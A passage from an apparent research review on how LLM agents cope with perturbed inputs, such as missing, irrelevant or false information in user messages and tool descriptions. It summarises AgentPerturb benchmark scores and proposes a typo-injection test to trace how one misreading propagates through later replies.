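Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPerturb*, used longer tasks. They altered the user's message, the agent's procedures, its stored history and its tool descriptions by removing information, adding irrelevant information or making some of the original information false. Across ten models, the average score fell from 70.3 to 55.0 on office work and from 25.0 to 18.4 on Toolathlon, a set of tasks that involve several applications. On the office tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 85.5 to 80.6 and Claude Opus 5 from 81.0 to 68.2. Each benchmark had only 25 tasks, so small differences between models mean little.

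Missing information in the user's message did the most damage on Toolathlon. In 30 failures that Xu and colleagues examined, DeepSeek-V4-Flash rarely treated the altered input as suspect and often carried the false information forward. In tests on a different model, rewriting a tool's description did about four times as much harm as adding or removing a tool. A tool with a false description still runs, so the agent gets no error message to reveal the mistake. If a model takes a misspelled word for another word, that error could also go unnoticed.

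Some agent tests reword users' requests. *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026) covers 29 types of paraphrased instruction in agents that act over several steps, and warns that a misread instruction can affect all later actions. Xu and colleagues also describe two earlier benchmarks, AgentNoiseBench and ReliabilityBench, that alter requests while keeping the tasks solvable. But a lower final score doesn't show whether one misreading caused later errors or the agent made several separate mistakes.

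A direct test could apply Turn Surgery to the user's side of the conversation. The tester would put one typo or synonym into an early message, have people confirm that the meaning is unchanged, and have the model regenerate all its later replies. Rerunning the conversation without the edit would show how often the outcome changes by chance. If the model misreads the edited message, the tester could check each reply to see whether the model corrects the misreading, ignores it or builds on it.
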